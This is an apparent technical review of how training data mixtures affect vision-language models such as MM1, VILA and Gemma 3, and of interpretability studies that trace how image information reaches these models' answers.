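### Captions, interleaved documents and plain text in MM1

MM1 is a family of VLMs that Apple designed after comparing many small variants. To compare training data, McKinzie, Gan and colleagues (*MM1*, 2024) joined a contrastively trained image encoder to a language model with 1.2 billion parameters and trained each variant for 200,000 steps. They tested the variants on three captioning benchmarks and five sets of questions, with zero, four or eight worked examples in the prompt.

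"MM1: Methods, Analysis & Insights from Multimodal LLM Pre-training" varied the proportions of captions and interleaved documents. As the share of captions rose, the average score without examples in the prompt rose from 25.8% to 39.3%. Interleaved documents mattered more when the prompt included examples. Variants trained on at least 50% interleaved data scored over 58% with four examples and over 61% with eight. With less interleaved data, these scores fell as low as 43.7% and 45%, respectively.

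Only the data changed here, so this is much better evidence that interleaved documents improve in-context learning than dos Santos and colleagues' comparison of finished models. McKinzie and colleagues suggest that the documents help because they resemble a prompt with several examples. Scores alone can't show whether the documents strengthened the induction circuit or only made it easier to use on images.

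The result without examples is harder to interpret. Three of the eight benchmarks test captioning, with the prompt "A photo of", which is how many captions begin. McKinzie and colleagues think these scores mostly reflect how well the training mixture matches the format of the test. The finished 3-billion-parameter MM1 scored 15.6% without examples on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and 46.4% with eight examples. The weights were the same both times, so the model could already process the photographs well enough to get the higher score. The examples probably helped by showing what kind of answer was expected. A low score without examples is therefore weak evidence that a model represents images poorly.

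Adding plain text to captions also raised scores when the prompt included examples, while adding it to interleaved documents lowered them slightly. Plain text contains no images, so it presumably helped by preserving the language model's ability to use a long prompt. Some of the benefit of interleaved documents may likewise come from their long text rather than their images. Apple settled on a mixture of 45% captions, 45% interleaved documents and 10% plain text.

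### Cutting web pages into pairs

In *VILA*, Lin, Yin and colleagues tested whether a web page's structure matters by separating its images from one another. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained a connector on captions. They then trained the connector and the language model on 25 million images from one corpus, or on a blend of two corpora, and finally on visual instructions.

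Lin and colleagues used COYO, a collection of web images with alt-text, and a subset of Multimodal C4. They made a third corpus by cutting the Multimodal C4 documents into pairs, each with one image and its assigned text. The image scores below are averages over two question sets and two captioning benchmarks. MMLU is a text-only test with four answer choices per question, so guessing gives 25%.

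| Training corpus | Image score, no examples | Image score, four examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2) | – | – | 46.0% |
| COYO | 51.1% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| Multimodal C4 cut into pairs | 46.4% | 44.5% | 32.4% |
| Multimodal C4 | 68.7% | 70.9% | 40.7% |
| Multimodal C4 and COYO | 69.0% | 71.3% | 40.2% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the benefit to the interleaved structure, because image-text pairs cut from the same pages did worst. However, cutting up the pages also removed text. For example, a page with two images and four passages yields pairs containing only two of the passages. COYO also has less text, with about 23 tokens per image compared with about 123 in Multimodal C4. The comparison therefore controlled for the number of images but not the amount of text. To isolate the effect of structure, one could split each page into single-image segments and keep all the text.

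Another possible explanation for the language model's poor answers to questions about images is that training on COYO damaged its use of language, since it then did little better than guessing on MMLU. McKinzie and colleagues report that pre-training on captions alone improved MM1's scores after instruction tuning, which would be surprising if captions were harmful in general. But MM1's instruction data included plain text, which may have repaired the damage, and the data in this VILA comparison did not.

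Lin and colleagues also moved all the images in each Multimodal C4 document to the front, which lowered the average score by 4.4% without examples and by 37.5% with four. In the multimodal textbook study, shuffling the images within Multimodal C4 documents hardly changed accuracy. Unlike moving the images to the front, shuffling keeps images and text alternating. The two results suggest that a model learns the alternating format from this corpus, and that which image appears in which place matters less.

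### A measurement across layers

Lin and colleagues examined the internals of their models when they tested whether to freeze the language model during training on Multimodal C4. The scores below are averages over the same four benchmarks.

| Language model during pre-training | Connector | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Transformer block | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Trained | Transformer block | 66.8 | 68.8 |
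| Trained | Linear layer | 68.7 | 70.9 |

In all three cases, instruction tuning later changed the language model's weights. Keeping them frozen during that stage as well lowered the scores to 13.4 and 37.5.

The first two models tie without examples but differ by 11 points with four. To explain this, Lin and colleagues compared the vectors of image and text tokens at each layer with a Chamfer measure based on cosine similarity. Such a measure usually pairs each vector with its closest match in the other set and averages the results. From image to text, the average at layer $l$ would be

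$$\frac{1}{|V_l|}\sum_{v\in V_l}\;\max_{t\in T_l}\;\cos(v,t)$$

where $V_l$ contains the image vectors and $T_l$ the text vectors. In the deeper layers, the similarity increased from the first model in the table to the third, as did the scores with four examples. Lin and colleagues propose that in-context learning with images requires this deep alignment.

Three models are a small sample for such a conclusion, and the third also has a different connector. Training the language model could improve in-context learning and raise the similarity without one causing the other. The result does show that benchmark scores can miss internal differences, since the first two models had the same average score without examples despite their different internal vectors.

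This experiment varied which weights were updated during training, not the data. Lin and colleagues did not report the same measurement for the models trained on COYO or on the cut-up pages, so it is unknown whether interleaved documents affect alignment in the deeper layers.

### More text during instruction tuning

Lin and colleagues also tried to repair the language model by adding a million text-only instructions to the visual ones. This raised the MMLU accuracy of the model trained on Multimodal C4 from 40.7% to 51.4%, about the same as the 51.2% Llama 2 reached after tuning on the text instructions alone. Its average image score rose from 68.7% to 71.0% without examples and from 70.9% to 72.1% with four examples.

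Lin and colleagues conclude that the model's text abilities were hidden rather than forgotten. This is plausible, because a million instructions are probably too few to reteach the knowledge tested by MMLU, given that Llama 2 learned from trillions of tokens. But the instructions also improved the original Llama 2 by about 5 points, so some of the recovery probably comes from practice at answering questions.

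Adding the text instructions also made captions more useful. With them, adding COYO to Multimodal C4 improved the image scores by 1.3 and 1.5 points, compared with only 0.3 and 0.4 points without them. This supports the idea that damage to the language model had been hiding what it learned from the captions. Training the COYO-only model on the same text instructions would test this more clearly.

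In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025) went further and made text the larger part of the instruction data. They first trained only a connector on 558,000 captions, then tuned each model on 186,000 examples from the same two collections, one of text tasks and one of image tasks, varying only the proportions. The two lowest shares of text match those in the instruction mixtures of LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian-1, another open VLM.

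| Share of text-only examples | Image score, 3B / 8B | Text score, 3B / 8B | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 57.5 / 59.5 | 58.7 / 65.5 | 117 million |
| 25% | 58.6 / 62.6 | 63.2 / 67.8 | 101 million |
| 75% | 59.1 / 62.3 | 64.5 / 71.6 | 60 million |

The models trained with 75% text-only examples had only 46,500 examples with images, compared with about 175,000 for those trained with 6%, but did at least as well on the image benchmarks. They also used about half as many training tokens, because each image takes up 576 tokens.

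Tu and colleagues interpret this as a transfer of knowledge and instruction-following from text to images. The transfer of instruction-following is better supported. Before instruction tuning, the models just repeated one answer to the yes-or-no questions in two of the five image benchmarks. Such a model can gain many points by learning to answer the question, which text can teach as well as images can. The experiment measured only scores, so it doesn't show that text improved the model's representations of images. The benchmarks test scene understanding and reasoning, and tasks that require finer visual detail might need more image data.

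### Adding images before text training ends

All these experiments began with a finished language model. *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (Keh, Mercat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether images should be introduced earlier. It used checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model saved 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way through training on 4.3 trillion tokens of text, as well as a model with random weights.

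The researchers trained each model on another 28 billion tokens, 90% text and 10% image captions, and then on LLaVA's instruction data, keeping the image encoder frozen throughout. To compare results across benchmarks, they subtracted the accuracy expected from guessing and averaged the adjusted scores.

Image and text scores improved as images were introduced later in the language model's training, up to 80% of the way through, but were lower when images were introduced after training had finished. On six image tasks, the model that started seeing images at the 80% point scored 2% better on average than the one that started at the end, even though it had learned from 860 billion fewer tokens of text.

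The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, may explain this difference. It falls gradually during text training, and Keh and colleagues let it keep falling when they added images from the 80% checkpoint. By the end of text training, the rate was too low for further learning, so they raised it and then lowered it again. They acknowledge that this could affect the result. Raising the rate at 80% as well would show whether the timing of the images matters by itself.

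The effect of the captions also depended on what the model had already learned. When training started from the 80% checkpoint, the best share of image data was 10% to 20%, and training on captions alone sharply lowered both image and text scores. When it started from random weights, both scores fell as captions were added. These runs were short, though, and Keh and colleagues suspect that longer training would change the pattern.

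Replacing some captions with visual instruction data at this stage lowered the image scores. Keh and colleagues suggest overfitting as one reason, and the models later trained on instruction data for four more passes. Larger models such as PaliGemma learn from questions and answers throughout pre-training, so the finding may not extend to them. The study used no interleaved documents and gave no worked examples in its tests, so it can't show whether early images help in-context learning. It also measured only scores, so it doesn't show how the models' internal mechanisms changed.

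### What the mixture does to scaling

When a model learns from images and text from the start, the mixture might also affect how large the model should be. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* describes 457 training runs, including 76 for each of four mixtures. The researchers fitted the loss on held-out data with

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. From this they estimated how the best model size and amount of data grow with the compute $C$, as $N \propto C^a$ and $D \propto C^b$.

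| Captions / interleaved / text | $a$ | $b$ | Exponent of loss with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 45 / 10 | 0.527 | 0.474 | −0.0492 |
| 40 / 20 / 40 | 0.518 | 0.486 | −0.0486 |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | 0.572 | 0.428 | −0.0463 |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 0.582 | 0.423 | −0.0488 |

With a hundred times more compute, the best model for the first mixture would have about 11 times as many parameters and train on 9 times as many tokens. For the last mixture, it would have about 15 times as many parameters and train on 7 times as many tokens. The researchers conclude that text-heavy mixtures favour larger models and caption-heavy mixtures favour more data. But when they refitted the law to random resamples of their runs, the standard deviation of $a$ was 0.088, which is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest values in the table. The loss fell at almost the same rate for every mixture.

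The kind of data used to measure the loss made a clearer difference. For the first mixture, they estimated that ten times more compute would lower the loss by about 13% on captions, 10% on interleaved documents and 9% on plain text. On captions, a model trained from scratch caught up with one that started from a pretrained language model after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but it could need up to a trillion on interleaved documents and text. This makes sense if predicting a long document relies more on knowledge that a language model already has.

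It is uncertain how well loss predicts other abilities. The scaling study reports that loss generally tracked benchmark scores, but McKinzie and colleagues found only a weak relationship in preliminary experiments and instead chose their settings by scores with eight examples in the prompt.

The scaling study also examined the internals of a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative feed-forward networks, or experts, in each layer. A small learned router sends each token to one of eight. If a fraction $p$ of an expert's tokens come from images, its specialisation is

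$$1 - H(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 for an even split, 0.53 if 90% of the tokens are of one kind and 1 if all of them are. Specialisation was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again in the last ones. The pattern was similar for captions and interleaved documents.

The training loss does not require the router to separate images from text, so some separation must have been useful. Models with learned routing also did better than models with one fixed expert for images and one for text, so sharing experts between the two seems useful too. However, the specialisation results come from one trained model tested on two kinds of data, so they don't show whether a model trained on more captions would divide its experts differently. Routing also shows only which weights process a token, not what those weights compute.

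### Why "caption-trained" and "interleaved-trained" are poor labels

Even the controlled comparisons rarely isolate one kind of data. The VILA model trained on Multimodal C4 used a CLIP encoder and a connector that had both learned from captions, so "interleaved-trained" describes only one of its training stages. McKinzie and colleagues point out that the training data of IDEFICS included PMD, a collection that contains COCO. The model's captioning ability therefore can't be credited to web pages alone.

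More recent recipes mix the data further. Keh and colleagues list the stages of Janus-Pro, a 2025 model from DeepSeek that starts from a finished language model. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) built research models from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP 2 encoders for *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, using code and data from the open LLaVA-OneVision project. The table compares these models with the final version of VILA.

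| Model | First stage with images | Second stage | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA | Captions, connector only | Interleaved documents and captions, with about equal numbers of images | Visual and text-only instructions |
| Janus-Pro | Several image tasks, no plain text | About 30% image data and 70% text | Fine-tuning on several tasks |
| Song and colleagues' models | 558,000 captions, connector only | 3.2 million questions, dialogues and captions, all weights | 20,000 examples of instructions or preferences, all weights |

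None of these models is purely caption-trained or interleaved-trained, and neither is Qwen3-VL, which learns from all these kinds of data. The second training stage of Song and colleagues' models, which the researchers describe as pre-training, already includes most of what developers call visual instruction data. A useful description of a model would give the proportions of each kind of data at each stage and the weights that training updated. For MM1, "45% captions, 45% interleaved documents and 10% text, all weights trained" is far more informative than "caption-trained" or "interleaved-trained".

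### Reinforcement learning after the other stages

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards for its own attempts instead of fixed answers. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four visual environments, including a box-pushing puzzle and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. The model's success rate in FrozenLake rose from 16% to 78%. Its accuracy on questions about still images of the environments, such as how many holes a grid contains, also improved, by up to about 11 percentage points. Supervised training on expert games did not improve these answers.

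Zhang and colleagues also measured how training on FrozenLake changed the model internally. A probe for the number of holes stayed between 66% and 69% accurate on the image encoder's output, but rose from 81% to 92% in the middle of the language model. Attention to the image, averaged over tokens, increased by about 5%. They then added a constant to the original model's attention scores for image tokens in the later half of its layers. This raised its accuracy on the FrozenLake questions from 28.9% to 33.9%, while favouring text tokens lowered it to 23.3%.

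The intervention is good evidence that more attention to the image can help, but the effect is small. The reported percentages are consistent with a 180-question test on which the model answered nine more questions correctly. The evidence that perception did not change is weaker. Even before reinforcement learning, the number of holes could be decoded much more accurately from the language model than from the encoder, although the language model gets all its image information from the encoder. The encoder probe therefore missed information that was there, and could also have missed a change in it. If the encoder's weights stayed fixed during training, the probe's unchanged result would not be evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

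Song and colleagues found that changing the training method changes the vision encoder. They trained copies of the same VLM on the same 20,000 images and questions, either with supervised tuning on the preferred answers or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses a rejected answer to each question. They then detached the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one comparison, the classifier was 1.8 percentage points more accurate after DPO than after supervised tuning. The VLMs trained with DPO also did better on benchmarks, mainly those that test reading charts and text in images.

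The DPO loss may explain why. It depends on the difference

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r)}$$

where $y^c$ is the preferred answer, $y^r$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a fixed earlier version. One pair in the data has two answers about the curtains in a photograph. Both begin "Yes, there are curtains on the window", but one then describes a floral pattern and the other describes white curtains. The words at the start have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out, and the model can lower the loss only through what follows. Supervised tuning rewards it for predicting the opening words too, most of which it could guess from the question.

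The two studies differ in training method, data and measurement, so they don't directly contradict each other. If DPO counts as reinforcement learning, as Song and colleagues assume, Zhang and colleagues' title is too broad as a claim about reinforcement learning in general. Their evidence comes from models trained with rewards in games, where the score depended on choosing good moves and no answer directly described the picture.

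## Which interpretability findings hold across differently trained models

Most researchers who study the internal mechanisms of VLMs use finished models and do not vary the training data. A finding that appears in models with very different training probably doesn't depend on one particular data mixture. Disagreements between studies are harder to interpret because the studies usually differ in their questions and methods as well as their models.

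*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) studied BLIP, an older model that brings image information into the question through cross-attention. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) and *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) worked mainly on LLaVA models, as Neo and colleagues did. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared three newer models, including Google's Gemma 3. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) and *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) have since traced computations in a smaller Gemma 3.

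| Study | Model | Training data | Weights updated | Task and method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and colleagues | BLIP | Image-text pairs, then visual questions | All | Colour questions; patching after adding noise to the image | Only the last layers restore the answer |
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA, multimodal Phi-2 | Captions, then instructions | Connector, then also the backbone | Factual questions; patching after changing the question | Early feed-forward layers matter most |
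| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Phi | Captions, then instructions | Connector, then also the backbone | Naming objects; removing tokens, attention knockout | Details of an object stay at its patches |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four LLaVA models | Similar to LLaVA-1.5 | Connector, then at least the backbone | Questions about photographs; attention knockout | The image reaches the answer through the question |
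| Nikankin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B, Gemma-3-12B | Broad mixtures that differ between models | At least the backbone | Five tasks as image and as text; circuit discovery | Image and text circuits barely overlap |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Broad mixture | At least the backbone | Captions, sums, counting; circuit tracing | Features joining sight and meaning appear from about layer 20 |
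| Damianos and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Broad mixture | At least the backbone | Captions; circuit tracing | Descriptive words depend on a few image regions |

LLaVA and Gemma 3 appear repeatedly in these studies, so there are fewer training recipes than studies. Comparing two studies of the same model can test their methods, but it can't show that a finding holds when the training data changes.

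### How image information reaches the answer

A LLaVA model could carry image information straight from the visual tokens to the position where the answer begins. It could also collect the information at the words of the question first. Zhang and colleagues tested both routes with attention knockout, mainly in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They used 5,525 questions of six types and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then blocked one route at a time in a window of nine layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer:

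$$100\times\frac{p_2-p_1}{p_1}$$

Here $p_1$ is the normal probability and $p_2$ the probability with the route blocked. A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 counts as −60%.

| Blocked route | Where it mattered | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | Layers 0 to 4 | About −60% on average |
| Image to question | Around layer 10 | About −21% for four question types, less for the other two |
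| Question to final position | Middle layers | Up to about −30% for questions offering two attributes |
| Image to final position | – | Negligible, with a slight effect for one question type |

To see why the image-to-question route mattered at two depths, Zhang and colleagues separated the patches showing an object named in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object's patches caused most of the drop around layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens first receive information from the whole scene and then from the relevant objects. However, if the objects cover only a small part of a picture, blocking the other patches blocks far more tokens, which could explain some of the early drop. Blocking equal numbers of patches would control for this.

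All four models showed a similar pattern, despite their different backbones and image resolutions. The rest of the picture contributed less to the early transfer in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 than in the 13-billion-parameter version, so a model's size can change how strongly it uses a route even when the training data are similar.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It estimates how much information about the prediction is available only from the visual vectors and how much only from the text vectors. Across six tasks, the vision-only information decreases through the layers, and the text-only information rises sharply near the end. We would expect this if attention moved visual information into the question. The rise alone is weaker evidence, since it could also include guesses based on the question's wording.

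Part of the information flow from image to answer follows from the architecture, since the answer comes after the image in any model of this type. Nikankin and colleagues observe such a flow in Qwen2-VL and credit Kaduri and colleagues with describing it in 2024. Their observation doesn't establish that Qwen2-VL also has LLaVA's two transfers through the question.

Neo and colleagues cut accuracy by up to a third when they blocked a direct route that Zhang and colleagues consider negligible. The wording of the questions may explain the disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked questions like "What is on the bed?", which contain no word for the object the model must name. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions name the object and offer two answers, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal. The model can gather visual details at the word "door", but it has no equivalent word at which to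 gather details of the unnamed object on the bed.

The measurements differ too, since one group recorded accuracy and the other recorded the probability of the answer. Neo and colleagues also started the model's reply with "It is a", which changes what the final position contains. Running both sets of questions through the same knockout would show which difference matters.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens at the final position to track the answer. In the middle layers, the probability of the correct answer in lower case rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. It then fell as the capitalised version replaced it. The capitalisation probably comes from the answer format in LLaVA's training data and has little to do with vision. If so, a model trained on the same questions with lower-case answers should not show this shift.

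### A disagreement within the LLaVA family

Basu and colleagues studied questions that require a model to recognise something in an image and recall a fact about it, such as which city a building is in. They ran LLaVA on the normal question, then replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal" so that the model no longer needed the image. They then copied activations from the normal run into the altered one to see which layers restored the original answer.

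In LLaVA-7B, the feed-forward networks in layers 1 to 4 had the strongest effect. In its text-only backbone, which received the name of the building or person instead of an image, the important layers were 4 to 7. Copying a single layer produced an effect in LLaVA, but the text-only model needed a window of at least five layers. Basu and colleagues conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts from earlier layers than text-only models do.

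The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visual training, because the two models received different questions. A text-only model may need several layers to combine "Space" and "Needle" into one landmark before it can recall the city, a step that a question about "this building" doesn't require. Basu and colleagues' patching experiment also doesn't directly trace image information, because they changed only the words of the question.

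They then edited one early feed-forward network to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Editing early layers worked better than editing later ones, though a successful edit doesn't prove that the model had stored the original fact in the edited layer.

Basu and colleagues' findings conflict most clearly with Neo and colleagues' on the last visual tokens. In LLaVA's first attention layer, the phrase "this building" drew most strongly on roughly the last 36 of the 576 visual tokens. Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens might summarise the image for the question, but they did not test this.

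Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA builds such a summary by blocking attention from the other visual tokens to the last row of the image. Accuracy stayed at its normal level whichever layers they blocked. They conclude that LLaVA doesn't rely on a summary in that row, at least for naming objects.

Both results could be right. Each row has 24 tokens, so the last 36 cover a row and a half, and the knockout still let 12 of them receive information from the rest of the image. Also, when the question tokens attend to the visual tokens in the first attention layer, the visual tokens have not yet exchanged information inside the backbone, so any summary they contain at that point must come from CLIP. Blocking attention in the backbone would not remove it.

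The last visual tokens might also receive more attention simply because they are closest to the question. Replacing these 36 tokens with an average vector before they enter the backbone would test whether the model's answers depend on their content. The test would have to cover both factual and object questions, since the model may use different information for each.

LLaVA models trained on similar data gave apparently conflicting results when studied with different tasks and methods. If one of the studies had used a model trained on web documents, readers could easily have attributed the conflict to the training data.

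### Why the last layers looked decisive in BLIP

Palit and colleagues obtained a very different result from BLIP. The model has separate networks for encoding the question and producing the answer, each with 12 layers. They distorted all 577 image vectors with noise, then restored one internal vector at a time from a run with the clean image. Their score for each vector was

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

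where each $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. The score is 0 if the repair does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the answer. Averaged over 200 questions about colour, only the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the answer decoder had a clear effect.

One interpretation is that BLIP barely uses the image until the end. Palit and colleagues also consider that the final layers may override the earlier ones. The architecture makes this plausible, because if a researcher repairs the word "colour" in layer 3, the later layers read the noisy image again through cross-attention and can undo the repair. The question encoder can't undo a repair to the last layer's output because no layers follow it.

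Patching can therefore favour late layers even if the model used the clean image much earlier. Removing the image connection from chosen layers would test this more directly. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) describes such an experiment on Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a newer cross-attention model. The scores are percentages of the full model's performance.

| Active cross-attention layers | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions | Compositional tests | Overall |
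|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10 to 65 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| All except 10 to 65 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Layers 15 to 65 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| All except 15 to 65 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

The model kept most of its performance without access to the image after layer 65, but not when it could access the image only outside the middle range of layers. Some of the remaining 39.5% may come from guessing without the image. The result shows that reliance on the last layers is not a general property of cross-attention. BLIP may still work differently, since the two models differ greatly in size and training.

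### Details of an object stay at its patches

The studies agree more about where an object's details are located. Neo and colleagues replaced some visual tokens with an average vector from other images before the tokens entered the backbone, then counted how many previously correct answers became wrong.

| Replaced tokens | Average number | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's patches and their neighbours | 33 | 86.7% | 96.2% |
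| Tokens with the highest estimated importance | 40 | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3 | 3.3% | 1.9% |

Earlier work on vision encoders had suggested that a few unusually long background vectors hold information about the whole image. Removing these vectors had little effect, but there were only about three per image. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 90 questions for LLaVA-1.5 and 53 for LLaVA-Phi, but the gap between the results for the object's patches and for random patches is too large for chance to explain.

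Damianos and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-3-4B. They estimated which image patches contributed to a descriptive word in a caption, then removed the ten most important. In their examples, these patches tended to show what the word described, and removing them made the model less likely to produce it. Gemma 3 merges 4,096 patches into 256 tokens and lets the image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so information about an object has more opportunity to spread across the image than in LLaVA's backbone.

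As a control, they asked questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" alongside an irrelevant photograph. Removing the ten highest-ranked patches hardly changed the answer. This shows that the model didn't need the image, but it is a weak test of the ranking method because removing any other patches would presumably have had no effect either. Their traces are more informative because they contain very few connections between the image and the answer.

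The agreement between LLaVA and Gemma 3 suggests that this finding doesn't depend on LLaVA's small instruction mixture. It may depend on something the models share, such as a vision encoder trained to match images with text (CLIP in LLaVA and SigLIP in Gemma). Neo and colleagues removed the tokens before the backbone could process them, so the locality they measured must already have existed in the output of the encoder and connector.

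### Image and text versions of the same task

A VLM can count the bananas in a photograph or the word "banana" in a list. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether it uses the same circuit for both. They made image and text versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, finding the colour of an object from its position, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging whether a scene is happy or sad.

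For each version, they estimated how much every attention head and feed-forward neuron contributed at each position. They kept the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. To compare the image and text sets, they used the same overlap measure as Shukor and Cord, but corrected it for chance:

$$\frac{o-r}{1-r}$$

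Here $o$ is the observed overlap and $r$ the overlap between random sets of the same sizes. An observed overlap of 0.28 with a random overlap of 0.10 would give 0.20.

Another test swapped part of one circuit for the corresponding part of the other. If the combined circuit still works, the two parts perform similar functions, even when they contain different components.

| Part of the prompt | Average overlap | Effect of swapping |
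|---|---|---|
| Image, or the text that replaces it | Near zero | As harmful as using random components |
| Question | 12% | Small |
| Final position | 38% | Small |

The overall overlap was 18%. In all three models, the components that processed the image had almost nothing in common with those that processed the equivalent text.

Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 both use separate circuits for images and text, which is some of the best evidence that a finding holds across different training. As Nikankin and colleagues note, Qwen2-VL's backbone began as a text-only model, while Gemma 3's learned from images during pre-training. If circuits were separate only because images were added late, Gemma 3's should share many more components than Qwen2-VL's, but they don't. The models also differ in other ways, which could have hidden some effect of early training on images.

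The low overlap appears to conflict with Shukor and Cord's finding that frozen language models use many of the same weights for images and text. Their overlap of 0.65, corrected for chance in the same way, would be 0.24 if they had kept 70% of the weights and 0.48 if they had kept 50%. They also compared weights across whole inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues compared the heads and neurons that matter for a particular answer, so the two methods can give different results for the same model.

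Even two circuits for the same text task might not overlap completely, because different prompts can give slightly different rankings. The overlap between circuits found from two halves of the same prompt set would be a useful second baseline. Prompt variation is less of a problem for the swapping results, because swaps test what the components do rather than whether they are identical.

### Giving image tokens more processing

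Nikankin and colleagues suspected that image vectors become similar to text vectors at layers too late for the similarity to be useful. They compared the vectors for an image with those for the equivalent text at each layer and found that similarity increased gradually. By the time it was high, the model had already moved much of the needed information to later positions in the sequence.

They therefore ran the model once, saved the image vectors from a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. On the five tasks, this "back-patching" raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap between image and text. It also helped on 3,000 ordinary questions from VQAv2. The circuit sizes below are percentages of all components, averaged over the five tasks.

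| Model | Text circuit | Image circuit | VQAv2 before | VQAv2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.4% | 7.4% | 65.0% | 68.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 8.6% | 17.4% | 62.2% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.8% | 14.4% | 65.7% | 70.3% |

Image circuits were larger than text circuits in every model, partly because an image has more positions. The gains may be somewhat too high, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one. If they used the same questions to choose that combination and to test it, some of the improvement would be due to chance.

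Back-patching the text, as a control, helped less than back-patching the image in about 79% of the comparisons, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. Factual recall was an exception in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, where the control did better in more than half of the comparisons. Repeating the procedure usually lowered accuracy, perhaps because it produced vectors that never occurred in training.

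Image vectors came to resemble text vectors faster in some models than in others. Gemma 3's were already similar to text through most of the network, but the model still used separate circuits for images and text and benefited from back-patching. The similarity of two vectors is therefore a poor guide to whether a model processes them with the same components. Gemma 3's higher similarity may come from its early exposure to images or from its architecture, which also differs from that of the other two models.

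Not every model did better on text than on images, either. Pixtral counted objects correctly in 66.1% of images but only 49.3% of lists, and it was slightly better at ordering colours in images.

### Features and circuits in Gemma 3

Feature-level methods could show what these separate components represent. Yang and colleagues used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a feed-forward network does to its input $x$:

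$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})\big)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers. Each transcoder expands the 2,560 numbers in $x$ into 163,840 possible features, keeps the 48 most active and uses those 48 to predict the feed-forward network's output.

They then held the attention patterns and other non-linear steps fixed for a particular prompt. This let them calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The resulting graph can contain thousands of features, so they grouped those with similar roles by hand.

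Yang and colleagues found that most features in the lower layers responded to either visual patterns or text. Features that combined how something looks with what it means appeared from about layer 20, or 59% of the way through the network. This broadly agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' figure of about 70% for a frozen Gemma 2. However, in an image of an addition problem, features for numerals combined appearance and meaning in lower layers.

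The researchers tested some of the circuits by changing them. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", then suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth. The later features and the answer changed to match Earth. This is good evidence that the features influence the answer, although they judged the changes by inspection and ran the experiments on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward networks.

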